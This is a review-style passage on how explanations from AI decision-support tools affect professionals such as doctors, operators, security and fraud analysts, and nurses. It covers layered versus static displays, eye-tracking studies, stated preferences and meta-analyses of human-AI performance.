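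*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) compared static and layered displays of the same material. Thirty-two participants read either a summary or a detailed account of the data behind a property recommendation tool, shown either all at once or in steps. They then rated their mental workload and wrote a critique of the system, which the researcher scored for accuracy, specificity and whether it identified problems with the data.

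Participants who read the detailed account in steps wrote the best critiques, and their workload was similar to that of participants who read only a summary. Those who saw all the detail at once did not consistently write better critiques than the summary groups. Showing the summary in steps made little difference, presumably because it was already short. Participants still preferred summaries.

This result favors layering, but the four groups were very small, with about eight people in each. Participants were also likely to read on because they had been given an explanation to study and knew of no patient waiting for a decision. A doctor who has to decide about a patient in the next minute may not read the detail that improved the critiques.

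### Would professionals open the right layer?

The main practical argument for layered explanations is that they save reading time. Suppose a doctor sees 60 AI scores a day and each full explanation takes 40 seconds to read. Reading them all would take 40 minutes. If the doctor instead reads a one-line reason for each score, which takes five seconds, and opens the full explanation for one in five, the average is 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 13 seconds per score, or 13 minutes a day.

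Layered explanations can also serve people with different needs. Several clinicians interviewed by Sheng and colleagues wanted to know immediately whether a model's training data came from their own hospital or another respected one, but were content to click a button for technical details. A cancer specialist and a dermatologist said that heat maps were easy to read and could appear beside the prediction. For them, a reasonable first layer might therefore include a heat map, even if a SHAP chart belonged in a later layer.

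Many of the systems in the review hide explanations until the user asks. For example, a tool for pathologists by Gu and others let the user open a card showing which parts of a tumour image had influenced the AI. The reasoning is that doctors need an explanation only when they disagree with the AI, and can then use it to decide who is right.

Looking at the explanation only after disagreeing with the AI works well when doctors form an opinion first and are right. It fails when they make the same mistake as the AI, because nothing prompts them to look. It also fails when the AI's score shapes their opinion from the start, since they may never disagree with it. A hospital that hides explanations by default therefore has more reason to hide the prediction too until the doctor has made a preliminary decision. Nine of the 12 clinicians thought that such a delay could help, especially for novices,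 but three pointed out that urgent warnings, such as those for sepsis, should appear at once.

Whether layers catch more errors than a static display depends on two things. Layers do better when:

share of users who open the layer × share of those who then notice the error > share who notice it in the static display

Suppose 30% of doctors would notice the mistyped breathing rate on a crowded static screen, and 60% would notice it in a tidy third layer if they opened it. Doctors would then catch the error more often with the layered display only if over half of them opened that layer. If 35% did, 21% would catch the error. A designer could raise that figure by showing the warning sooner, for instance by opening the third layer automatically when a reading differs sharply from those around it. This would help only with errors that software can anticipate.

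Figures on how often doctors open explanations are missing, and experiments on these lay participants can't supply them. In *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), 24 users of a tutoring program opened an explanation for about three-quarters of the hints they received, but use varied widely between them. Users who are there to learn have more reason to open explanations than doctors with patients waiting.

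The ideal trial would give professionals the same content in static and layered form, include wrong advice, and record which layers they open. The papers that Sheng and colleagues reviewed mainly show what designers have built and why, not whether layers improve decisions. Bogani and colleagues describe a dermatology experiment by Furby and others in which experts could edit the features that a model had detected. However, the experiment had no comparison group with fixed features or with the AI's answer alone, so it cannot show what the editing added.

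Some of the lay results probably apply to professionals better than others. Interactive displays took longer in the experiments by Liu and by He, and professionals would probably also need extra time for the reading and clicking. The gap between liking an explanation and making better decisions has also appeared among clinicians, who rated sepsis advice as more useful with a SHAP chart but followed it no more often.

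The amount of over-reliance is much less likely to carry over from online participants to professionals. A loan officer or a pathologist may recognise a bad reason that an online participant would accept, and has a professional reputation at stake. Professionals also use a system for months, so they could learn which layers are worth opening, or they could stop opening any, particularly if the AI is usually right. An experiment with ten cases cannot show which would happen.

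### Official guidance

The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, and the Alan Turing Institute advise organisations in joint guidance to layer their explanations of AI decisions, giving the most relevant explanation first and making others available underneath. They focus mainly on people affected by a decision, such as refused loan applicants, who have time and a strong reason to read further. The advice may suit these people better than the professionals who make the decisions.

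The European Union's AI Act covers professional users more directly. Article 13 concerns whether organisations that use a high-risk system can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system should be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. Neither article prescribes a format, and a display could serve one aim at the expense of the other. In He and colleagues' experiment, people who used the dashboard or the rule-based chats found the AI more understandable and predictable than those who saw only its advice, but they were also more likely to follow it when it was wrong.

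## Simulator and task studies of operators, analysts and data scientists

In most of the medical experiments, users considered one patient at a time, and nothing changed while they read. A ship's navigator or a nuclear operator watches a situation that keeps developing, so reading an explanation takes time away from watching. Security and fraud analysts work through a queue, so extra reading on one case delays the others. Researchers in these fields have tended to ask how much an explanation should contain and how much time it takes, rather than whether it should be a picture or text.

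### Three levels of transparency

In research on operators, *transparency* means how much a system shows of its own plans and reasoning. Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory and her colleagues divided it into three levels, which *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* defines as follows:

1. what the system is doing and plans to do
2. its reasoning
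3. what it expects to happen

The model is named after *situation awareness*, an operator's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Suppose a ship's automatic collision-avoidance system is about to turn the ship. At level 1, it displays "Turning 20 degrees to starboard". Level 2 adds "because a ferry is crossing from the right and we must give way". Level 3 adds "We will pass behind it in six minutes, with 0.8 nautical miles to spare".

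Most of the explanations that doctors saw in the medical experiments belong to level 2. A risk score predicts the patient's future, but not what will happen if the doctor takes the advice. The navigator's third message is also easy to check, because the radar will show within a minute or two whether the gap is opening as predicted, while a doctor may wait days to learn whether a patient needed intensive care.

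The levels describe content, and each could appear as a sentence, an icon or a line on a chart. Experimenters usually add them one by one, comparing level 1 alone with levels 1 and 2 together, and then with all three. This tests how much to show, but not whether users should open layers themselves. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues did study user choice, and found that letting operators choose their own level made them no more accurate than a fixed setting did. Because level 3 appears only on top of level 2, the usual design also can't show whether a forecast would be enough without the reasons.

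In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had people play the part of an operator directing several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Earlier research had suggested that transparency increases operators' workload and slows their responses. Mercado and colleagues found that transparency improved performance without either effect.

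One possible reason for this result, despite the extra reading, is that the operator would otherwise have had to work out some of the information, such as when each vehicle would arrive. In the cost-benefit account by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people check more when a display provides such information because checking takes less effort.

*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two experiments based on the same model. It also found better performance, and concluded that the gains need not come with a higher workload. Operators trusted the agent more as the display became more transparent, but their trust stopped rising when the display also showed the agent's uncertainty. Designers should arguably want this, because an agent's uncertainty is a reason for operators to be cautious.

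### Working operators

Even small studies of trained operators are more informative than studies of people playing operators in a simulator, because people playing the role have no habits from years of doing the job and no other duties to neglect.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. This directly tested whether professionals understood a display, which few of the medical experiments attempted. But a navigator who interprets a planned manoeuvre well could still be too slow to overrule a dangerous one.

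The European ARTIMATION project compared three levels of explanation for a tool that resolves conflicts between aircraft. The participants were 10 experienced air traffic controllers and 11 students. With so few participants, the study could detect only a very large difference between the two groups.

In experiments with nuclear operators, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that transparency had benefits when the automation worked at the level of individual components, but a third experiment did not reproduce them for automation that carried out procedures itself. They advise caution in applying the transparency principle to software that acts as an agent.

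An operator can check a message about a single valve against the valve's reading. Automation that carries out a whole procedure takes many steps, each with its own reasons, and the operator may have lost track of them by the time something goes wrong. This is only a guess at the cause, but such automation does differ from diagnostic AI, which makes a recommendation and leaves the decision to the doctor. The medical experiments on formats may therefore be a poor guide to systems that act first and explain as they go.

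### What security analysts say they need

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers for signs of attack. Its software raises alerts, and analysts decide which ones are real. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 3,832 alerts a day, of which 62% go unread. If analysts read the remaining 1,456 and each explanation took an extra ten seconds, the team would spend about four more hours a day reading.

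Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 people who worked in these centres and interviewed 24, of whom nine sorted incoming alerts, 11 investigated the serious ones, and four were senior analysts or threat hunters, who look for attacks the software has missed. All had at least a year's experience. When sorting alerts, they wanted a short summary, the evidence of an attack and a recommended next step. They rarely mentioned using charts of feature contributions, and one called the graphics "OK". Several wanted a timeline connecting related alerts, because a failed login, a change of privileges and a large file transfer may be three stages of one attack.

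Much of the problem lies in the content of explanations. For a failed login, a SHAP chart might show long bars for the username "admin" and the source address. A more useful explanation would add that this machine has no "admin" account and that the same address has tried several other machines. Putting the chart into sentences would not supply those facts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, reports that the most persistent obstacles include explanation formats that do not correspond to security concepts, poor integration with analysts' tools, and delays during live investigations.

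Rastogi and colleagues found that participants were willing to accept explained outputs even from a less accurate system, provided the explanation seemed relevant and cited evidence. The researchers treat this as a sign that explanations are valuable. But this willingness could equally lead to over-reliance, because the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues found that true statements in support of a wrong diagnosis were especially persuasive.

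Rastogi and colleagues also propose a curve on which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls with too much. They built it by coding interview remarks for trust and complexity and averaging the scores. The curve summarises what analysts said about detail, and nobody has measured how their decisions change along it. The paper also reports that adapting the display to each analyst's role cut the time per alert from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes, but it does not give the number of participants or the method of comparison, so the figures are weak evidence.

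Shorter queues may not reduce the burden on security analysts. The University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* describes interviews with 32 security professionals, who now handle fewer cases but receive dense supporting material with each one. Singh, the researcher, calls this "explanation load". The analysts had to decide whether the AI's conclusion was convincing enough to act on and whether they could defend it later, much as doctors do when they make an entry in a patient's record.

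### A test with security alerts

Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, measured decisions as well as opinions. The 24 participants, 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security, judged whether simulated alerts were real threats, harmless anomalies or false alarms. Each of them saw four alerts with each of four displays:

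- *Confidence* showed the AI's certainty as bars and colours.
- *Text* gave two or three sentences that moved from an observation to a conclusion.
- *Counterfactual* stated what would have changed the result, such as the sender's address not being on a list of known threats, and sometimes had sliders for testing other values.
- *Layered* showed a confidence bar, with a button that revealed written reasons.

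| | Confidence | Text | Counterfactual | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload (out of 100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Decisions changed after reading | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Participants were significantly more accurate with the layered display than with confidence or text alone, but not significantly more accurate than with the counterfactual display. They were fastest with text. The counterfactual display took about 4.5 seconds longer and had the highest workload. The extra time and workload would matter far more in a busy security centre than in a test with 16 alerts.

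Participants made only 96 judgements with each display (24 people × 4 alerts), so the gap between 82% and 71% is about 11 judgements. The layered display contained both the confidence bar and the written reasons, so its advantage over either one may come from the extra information rather than the layering. Testing a static display with both would have separated these two possible causes.

More seriously, Rajhans does not report accuracy separately for alerts where the AI was right and where it was wrong, so the gains may only show that users agreed more often with advice that was mostly correct. The paper calls the 23% of changed decisions justified, but its definition counts any change of mind, including from a right answer to a wrong one.

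The results also combine analysts with students. Rajhans writes that novices trusted the text too readily and that professionals preferred explanations they could manipulate, but gives no separate figures for the two groups. Rajhans, who works for a security company, calls the design advice preliminary, which seems right. The experiment is a reason to run a larger trial of layered displays with working analysts, but it does not show that such displays make them more accurate.

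### Fraud analysts and real transactions

Online shops use models to score each order for fraud risk. Software approves the low-risk orders and rejects the high-risk ones, and human analysts review those in between. In two experiments, the same three professional fraud analysts reviewed orders from a real shop. The outcomes of these orders were already known.

The first, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), showed the analysts the details of each order alone, then added the model's score, and finally added an explanation. The explanation listed the six most influential features in words, coloured red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. The explanations came from three methods: SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, which is designed for models built from decision trees.

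The analysts judged 62.0% of orders correctly from the details alone, 51.0% with the score added, and between 56.5% and 59.7% with explanations. None of the three explanations changed accuracy significantly compared with the score without an explanation. The score made analysts about 15 seconds faster per order, and explanations did not significantly change that.

Explanations seem to improve accuracy compared with the score alone but reduce it compared with no AI, so anyone who ignored statistical significance could draw opposite conclusions by leaving out one of the three stages. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) identifies a similar gap in an earlier experiment by Lundberg and others, in which five anaesthetists used a system with SHAP explanations to predict low blood oxygen.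 The experiment compared this with doctors working without AI, so the benefit may have come entirely from the prediction.

Jesus and colleagues had also selected the orders so that half were fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 15% fraud rate, which matches what analysts face at work, and increased the sample to 500 orders for each display. They let analysts pass doubtful orders to a senior colleague, as they would on the job. They also added two sham explanations, one listing random features and the other irrelevant details such as the last two digits of an IP address.

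### Counting what mistakes cost

With 15% fraud, an analyst who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, which is better than the analysts managed with any display. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of this job. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead calculated how much revenue the wrong decisions lost, using costs based partly on what the analysts told them. With their values, the formula is:

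share of revenue lost = (0.8 × value of genuine orders rejected + 3 × value of fraudulent orders approved) ÷ (4 × value of all genuine orders)

Rejecting a genuine $100 order loses $80, because the customer may pay another way but may also never return. Approving a fraudulent $100 order loses $300, which allows for fees, penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. If all orders had the same value, approving everything would be 85% accurate but would lose 0.15 × 3 ÷ (0.85 × 4), or about 13% of revenue. The 4 in the denominator includes future purchases by satisfied customers.

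| Display | Revenue lost | Seconds per order | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Passed to a senior analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| With score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
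| With score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| With score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

The score saved the analysts time without significantly changing the revenue lost. None of the explanations improved on the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The sham explanations led to about the same losses as the real lists of features.

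Amarasinghe and colleagues added a 600-second penalty for every order passed to a senior analyst. If the average times include this penalty, as their description suggests, it accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved by showing the score. Without the penalty, an order took roughly 44 seconds with the details alone, 38 with the score, and 42 to 49 with a real explanation. This would mean the analysts spent 4 to 11 seconds on each explanation, similar to the time that heat maps and text added for the doctors who read chest X-rays.

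The explanations may also have led analysts to catch less fraud. At a 15% fraud rate, about 75 of the orders reviewed with each display were fraudulent. The analysts caught roughly 37 of these with the score alone and 29 or 30 with the real explanations. The drop was not statistically significant, but catching fraud is an analyst's main task, so a larger trial should test for it.

The three analysts said they were sure of their decision on 24% of orders with the score alone, 27% with SHAP (not a significant increase), 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. They gave the sham explanations low ratings, so they could tell that something was wrong, yet they did not pass on more of those orders. Sivaraman and colleagues found a similar gap between ratings and behaviour among intensive care clinicians, so the gap seems to occur both in work under time pressure and in medical treatment.

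Everyone saw the displays in the same sequence, with the details first, SHAP next and the sham explanations last. By the end, the analysts may have learned to ignore the list, which would make real and sham explanations look more alike than they are. There were also only three analysts, so their shared habits could explain much of the results, however many orders they reviewed.

The task also limited how much the explanations could help, because most of the orders had scores between 500 and 617 out of 1,000, the range in which the model was least certain. A list of reasons for a middling score will often contain some features that suggest fraud and others that do not, which an experienced analyst has probably noticed already. In interviews, the analysts asked instead for information on how the highlighted features had related to past decisions, and for a screen that made the relevant details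 prominent so they would not have to search the whole order.

That request fits Larkin and Simon's account of why location matters in a display. Neither experiment tested it, because all the explanations had the same format and differed only in content. The results are good evidence against adding a list of influential features to this particular screen, but they don't show whether marking the same features within the order details would save time.

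### Data scientists and their own charts

Data scientists build predictive models for a living, so similar results among them would be hard to blame on never having learned to read a SHAP chart. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur et al., 2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 about charts meant to help them find problems in a model. Some of the charts came from SHAP, and others described a simpler kind of model that adds up a separate effect for each input, so the chart shows what the model actually calculates.

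Few of the participants could describe accurately what the charts showed, and many trusted them too much. Unfaithful explanations cannot fully explain this, because the simpler model's charts were faithful by design. Some AI specialists therefore share the difficulty that medical students had with SHAP charts in the experiment by Rago and colleagues. Professional experience alone is weak grounds for leaving out a note on what the bars mean, even though expertise reversal implies that a data scientist can do without one.

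Data scientists use these charts to check a whole model before anyone uses it, usually with time to investigate, whereas doctors and fraud analysts use them to judge individual recommendations. Misreading a chart at this stage can do more damage than misreading one when treating a single patient, because a data scientist who is reassured by a faulty chart may release a model that gives bad advice to every doctor who uses it.

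## What professionals look at, open and say they prefer

An explanation can improve a decision only if the user reads it. Most of the experiments described so far recorded what people decided, and some timed them, but researchers cannot tell from a slow decision whether the user was studying the explanation or the patient's record. They can learn more by tracking users' eyes or counting how often users open an explanation. They can also ask professionals which formats they prefer, although the answers do not always match what the same people look at.

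### Eye tracking in a simulated intensive care unit

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) asked 19 intensive care doctors to treat six simulated patients with sepsis. The doctors examined a mannequin, a vital signs monitor and a paper chart, then prescribed fluids and vasopressors. After that, a large screen by the bed showed the AI's recommended doses, and the doctors could keep or change their prescription. Glasses with built-in cameras recorded where they looked.

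The researchers invented the recommendations. The doses were safe for four of the patients and dangerously high or low for the other two. The screen also showed four explanations, one in each corner:

- a sentence on how much better the AI rated these doses than the alternatives
- the AI's prediction of how changing the doses would affect the risk of death
- the five inputs that mattered most
- the three past cases that had influenced the AI most

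Nagendran and colleagues counted *fixations*, moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Doctors fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe (p = 0.002). Most of the increase came from looking at the recommendation itself. Average fixations on the explanations rose from 75 to 94, which was not a significant difference, and the researchers found no clear sign that the explanations protected doctors from bad advice.

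This is only weak evidence that doctors ignore explanations when they need them most. The rise from 75 to 94 is 25%, not far below the 37% rise for the whole screen, and the researchers calculated that their sample was too small to detect such a difference. Each patient's explanations were also the same whether the recommended doses were safe or dangerous, so they were not designed to expose the danger. A doctor who saw an absurd dose had good reason to reject it without reading further.

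The study also compared how much the doctors looked at each explanation with how much they would have looked at an area of that size by chance:

| Explanation | Gaze compared with chance |
|---|---|
| Past cases | 6.1 times |
| Predicted risk of death | 5.3 times |
| Advantage over other doses | 4.2 times |
| Most important inputs | 3.3 times |

The past cases attracted the most attention relative to their size, but the doctors rated their usefulness at only 1.4 out of 4, compared with 3.2 for the explanations overall. The cases probably held attention longer than the ranked inputs because they were mostly text, which took longer to read whether or not it helped, while the ranked inputs were mostly a picture. The number of fixations did not correlate with the usefulness rating for any of the four explanations. In the same team's earlier prescribing experiment, ratings also did not correlate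 with how closely doctors followed the advice.

People usually blink less when they concentrate. These doctors blinked about 24 times a minute while looking at the AI's output and 12 times a minute while looking at the patient, monitor and chart (p = 0.002), so they may have read the AI's output less closely than the clinical information. But they saw the AI's output only after they had examined the patient and chosen a dose, when the hardest part of the work may have been over.

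### Dermatologists look longer when they disagree

The dermatologists in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* diagnosed 16 images of moles and melanomas with plain AI predictions, then diagnosed the same images again with explanations. The researchers cite evidence that doctors seldom remember individual medical images, so the gain in accuracy may owe little to recognising them. Eye tracking gave these average numbers of fixations per image:

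| | Dermatologist agreed with the AI | Dermatologist disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| Prediction and explanation | 16.7 | 22.7 |

Dermatologists looked 38% more when they disagreed with a plain prediction than when they agreed with it, and 36% more when the prediction came with an explanation. Disagreement may not have been the cause, since a difficult image would lead to both more looking and more disagreement. The explanations added about three fixations whether the dermatologists agreed or disagreed. Fixations lasted 0.3 seconds on average, so this added a second or less. The dermatologists may have needed less time for images they had already seen, which would hide some of the extra time they took to look at the explanations. When the AI was wrong, the number of fixations did not differ significantly with and without explanations.

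More experienced dermatologists made fewer fixations. The correlation between experience and number of fixations was −0.44 for plain predictions and −0.31 for explained ones. This makes gaze hard to interpret as a measure of understanding. A brief look may come from an expert who recognises a melanoma immediately or from a careless reader, and a long look may come from someone checking an explanation carefully or from someone who cannot make sense of it.

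For an explanation to prevent an error, the user has to look at it, notice that something is wrong with it, and reject the advice for that reason. Eye tracking measures only the first step, so it can show that an explanation did not help but not that it did. A chart that a doctor never looked at, for example, cannot have changed his mind. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment with non-clinicians in which explanations made advice more influential, regardless of the explanations' quality. Those participants may have taken the presence of an explanation as a sign that the advice was good.

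A more informative experiment would plant a mistake in the explanation, record who looked at it, and ask those people what was wrong. This would distinguish users who missed the mistake because they never looked from those who looked but didn't recognise it. The first group might need a more prominent display, while the second would need a clearer explanation or more training.

### Hiding explanations until the user disagrees

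Sheng and colleagues cite four medical systems that follow a pattern they call "Hiding Explanations by Default", in which users open an explanation when they want one, often after disagreeing with the AI.

The dermatologists disagreed with the plain predictions in 109 of the 753 cases in the gaze analysis, or 14%. If they had opened an explanation only when they disagreed, they would have skipped about six out of seven explanations.

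The same figures suggest that, with plain predictions, at least a quarter or so of the dermatologists' errors were ones the AI also made. The dermatologists were wrong in about 20% of cases. Even if the AI was right every time they disagreed, disagreements would account for errors in only 14% of cases. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, the dermatologist must have agreed with a wrong prediction in at least another 5% or so. This estimate is rough because the gaze figures cover only part of the sample. A dermatologist who opened explanations only after disagreeing would not have seen the AI's reasons in any of these shared errors, though nobody knows how many the reasons would have prevented.

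This pattern's popularity is not evidence that it works. Sheng and colleagues included only systems whose developers had justified their designs, and treated these as examples of best practice. They also interviewed clinicians because some of the justifications rested mainly on the designers' own views. In a workshop with 14 interface designers, one designer first drew a screen with all the patient data, predictions and supporting evidence, then used the patterns to simplify it. A design can spread this way before anyone has tested how it performs when the AI's advice is wrong, and it is still unclear from the experiments on explanations shown on demand whether this one is safe.

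Another way to save reading time is to leave out the weakest reasons instead of hiding them all. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, the system displayed every explanation it generated, including low-confidence ones, and dermatologists were not significantly more accurate than with plain predictions. The later eye-tracking study showed only the highest-confidence explanation, and accuracy did improve. The researchers suspect that the longer display confused people. But the later study also used a more accurate model and gave dermatologists fewer other tasks, so the shorter display may not be the reason for the improvement.

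### Nurses checking their own shifts

*Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* covers the first six months (July to December 2023) of everyday use of a nurse-scheduling system at a Taiwanese teaching hospital. The hospital gave all 156 nurses an hour of training in the system and its SHAP explanations, and 82 of them (52.6%) went on to view the explanations regularly.

"Regularly" here means at least once per scheduling cycle, so a nurse who looked up one unwelcome night shift each month and never checked the others would count as a regular viewer. The figure is the share of people who made some use of the explanations, and it doesn't show how many of the recommendations they checked.

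Nurses who viewed explanations more often were more satisfied (r = 0.456), a relationship that accounts for about 21% of the variation in satisfaction. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the explanations made nurses happier with their schedules or whether nurses who already liked the system explored it more.

Average satisfaction rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5 after the hospital introduced the system, but the schedules also improved. Novices, who made up 27% of the nurses, had been working 42% of the night shifts, and the new system cut that to 27%. By the third month, 148 of the 156 nurses had adopted the system. The researchers attribute much of this adoption to the explanations, but the hospital did not try the system without them, so fairer shifts alone could explain its popularity.

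In a survey, 122 nurses reported that the explanations helped them understand their shifts, and at least 40 of them were not regular viewers. Some may have looked only occasionally. Others may have seen an explanation through a manager, since one manager described showing it to anyone who questioned an assignment. A count of how many nurses opened the explanations would miss cases where one professional shows an explanation to another to settle a dispute.

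The 52.6% figure is probably a poor guide to how often doctors would open explanations. The nurses were looking at decisions about their own work schedules, which each last a month. A doctor who receives dozens of risk scores a day has less time for each and less personal reason to question it. To learn whether explanations prevent mistakes, a hospital would need to record which explanations doctors opened, whether they opened them before deciding, what they decided and whether the AI was right. Even then, doctors who open explanations may make fewer mistakes because they are more careful in other ways.

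### What cardiologists and pathologists say they want

For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, researchers interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and one internist in Germany. They showed them a prototype that predicts when a patient's heart failure is about to get worse, using seven blood values. Each person saw three explanations of the same prediction:

- a SHAP chart with a bar for each value
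- a table of counterfactuals, with three rows of altered blood values and the risk for each
- a rule in words, which gave thresholds for two of the values and put the risk between 67% and 100%

Twelve of the 15 professionals ranked the SHAP chart first, two chose the rule and one chose the table. One cardiologist said that in everyday practice "visualization beats text". However, the chart covered all seven values and the rule only two, so the ranking does not show that they would prefer a chart to a paragraph with the same content.

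Ten of the 15 participants said the SHAP chart matched their own view of the patient. Its longest bar was for NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, as a cardiologist would expect. Ten people also criticised the rule as too simple, in some cases because it contained only what they already knew. Participants were judging whether the chart was plausible, and its familiarity may have made it seem trustworthy. But a model that made a wrong prediction from the same values might have produced an equally familiar chart.

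The interviews also revealed misunderstandings that a ranking would not have shown. Six people initially read the three rows of the counterfactual table as one patient's results over time, although the interviewers had briefly introduced each format. Others worried about what a doctor might do after reading the table correctly. The table showed a lower risk with higher haemoglobin, and one cardiologist warned that this could prompt a colleague to order an unnecessary transfusion. The cardiologist also noticed that one row contained a sodium level no patient could survive.

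Pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope, also seem to favour pictures. Evans and Retzlaff (2022), in *The Explainability Paradox*, studied users' responses to sample explanations for digital pathology, and the pathologists clearly preferred the visual ones. *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, a study of explanations for grading prostate cancer, attributes this preference to the way pathologists think and work, and cites it to support its own choice of visual methods. Preferences can therefore influence which formats researchers test, and a less popular format might never be tested even if it would help people catch errors.

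Professionals sometimes prefer text to pictures. In a study by Kayser and colleagues, doctors and students reading chest X-rays ranked text first and heat maps last. Heat maps don't identify a specific finding, and professionals may prefer whichever format gives them specific facts fastest.

### What a preference is evidence of

Doctors misled by an explanation usually do not know it. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis because of a fluent paragraph will probably remember the paragraph as helpful unless he later learns how the patient fared, so a survey straight after the task would record the harm as a benefit. This may partly explain why the text that doctors liked in the chest X-ray experiment also led them to make more errors. The cardiologists discussed only one example and never had to decide whether to reject a wrong prediction, so their ranking cannot show which format would have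 helped them do so.

Preferences are better evidence of whether people will use a tool. An explanation that would help people catch many errors is of little use if they find it too tiresome to open. Seven of the 15 people in the heart failure study complained that the counterfactual table was too dense or took too long to read, which is a good reason not to put it on the first screen that staff see in a busy clinic. Pathologists also work under time pressure, and *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* (2020) notes that it remains unclear how to use attention maps or confidence scores effectively in their diagnoses.

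Interviews are also a good way to find out what information is missing. One designer in the workshop run by Sheng and colleagues had worked with clinicians who wanted to know what evidence supported or contradicted an AI's decision. The designer showed them how much each input contributed to the decision, but the clinicians had wanted published research. Comparing charts with sentences would not have uncovered this mistake, because both would have contained the wrong information. Another designer cautioned that clinicians often struggle to specify what they need, so developers may have to show them a prototype before they can explain what it lacks.

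Some requests would also make the AI's advice easier to check. For example, participants in the heart failure study wanted to see normal ranges and changes over time beside the SHAP bars. In the earlier example of the mistyped breathing rate, a small graph of the four readings would have let the doctor see, without opening another layer, that 38 was far from the other values of 18 and 19.

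## What pooled reviews show and how large a study must be

Many of the experiments on professionals had fewer than 30 people per display, so any one of them could easily miss a real difference or exaggerate a small one. A *meta-analysis* combines many experiments into one average and gives more weight to the more precise results. Because experiments score performance in different ways, reviewers first convert each result to a common scale:

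standardised difference = (average score in one group − average score in the other) ÷ standard deviation of individual scores

If doctors' accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.2 is a gain of 2 points. By convention, researchers call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

### Explained advice against plain advice

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled nine articles in which people chose between categories. People who received AI advice with explanations did 0.59 standard deviations better than people with no AI. But they did only 0.07 standard deviations better than people who received AI advice without explanations, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. If accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a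 gain of 0.07 standard deviations is less than one point.

The effect varied a lot around this average. Schemmer and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of another such experiment would probably fall. It ran from −0.59 to 0.74, or from about 6 points worse to 7 points better on the same assumption. So explanations may make a real difference in a particular system, but this analysis doesn't show whether they would help or hurt.

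*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a larger analysis, covering 27 articles. Haag compared explained advice with plain advice across 7,706 participants and again found that the explanations added little. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the real benefit may be smaller still.

Haag also compared three types of explanation: feature attribution (which inputs mattered), counterfactuals and examples. Type alone made no significant difference to performance. This is the closest any of these meta-analyses comes to comparing formats, but Haag groups them mainly by content. Feature attribution includes both a heat map on an X-ray and a bar chart of blood tests, so the analysis cannot show whether one works better than the other. Haag interprets the results with cognitive fit theory, but averaging over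 many tasks could cancel out the differences between tasks that the theory predicts.

### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

Explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Compared with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, the combination scored −0.25 with an explanation and −0.21 without one. Compared with people alone, it scored 0.62 with an explanation and 0.65 without one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to focus less on explanations and more on other questions, such as how to divide work between people and AI.

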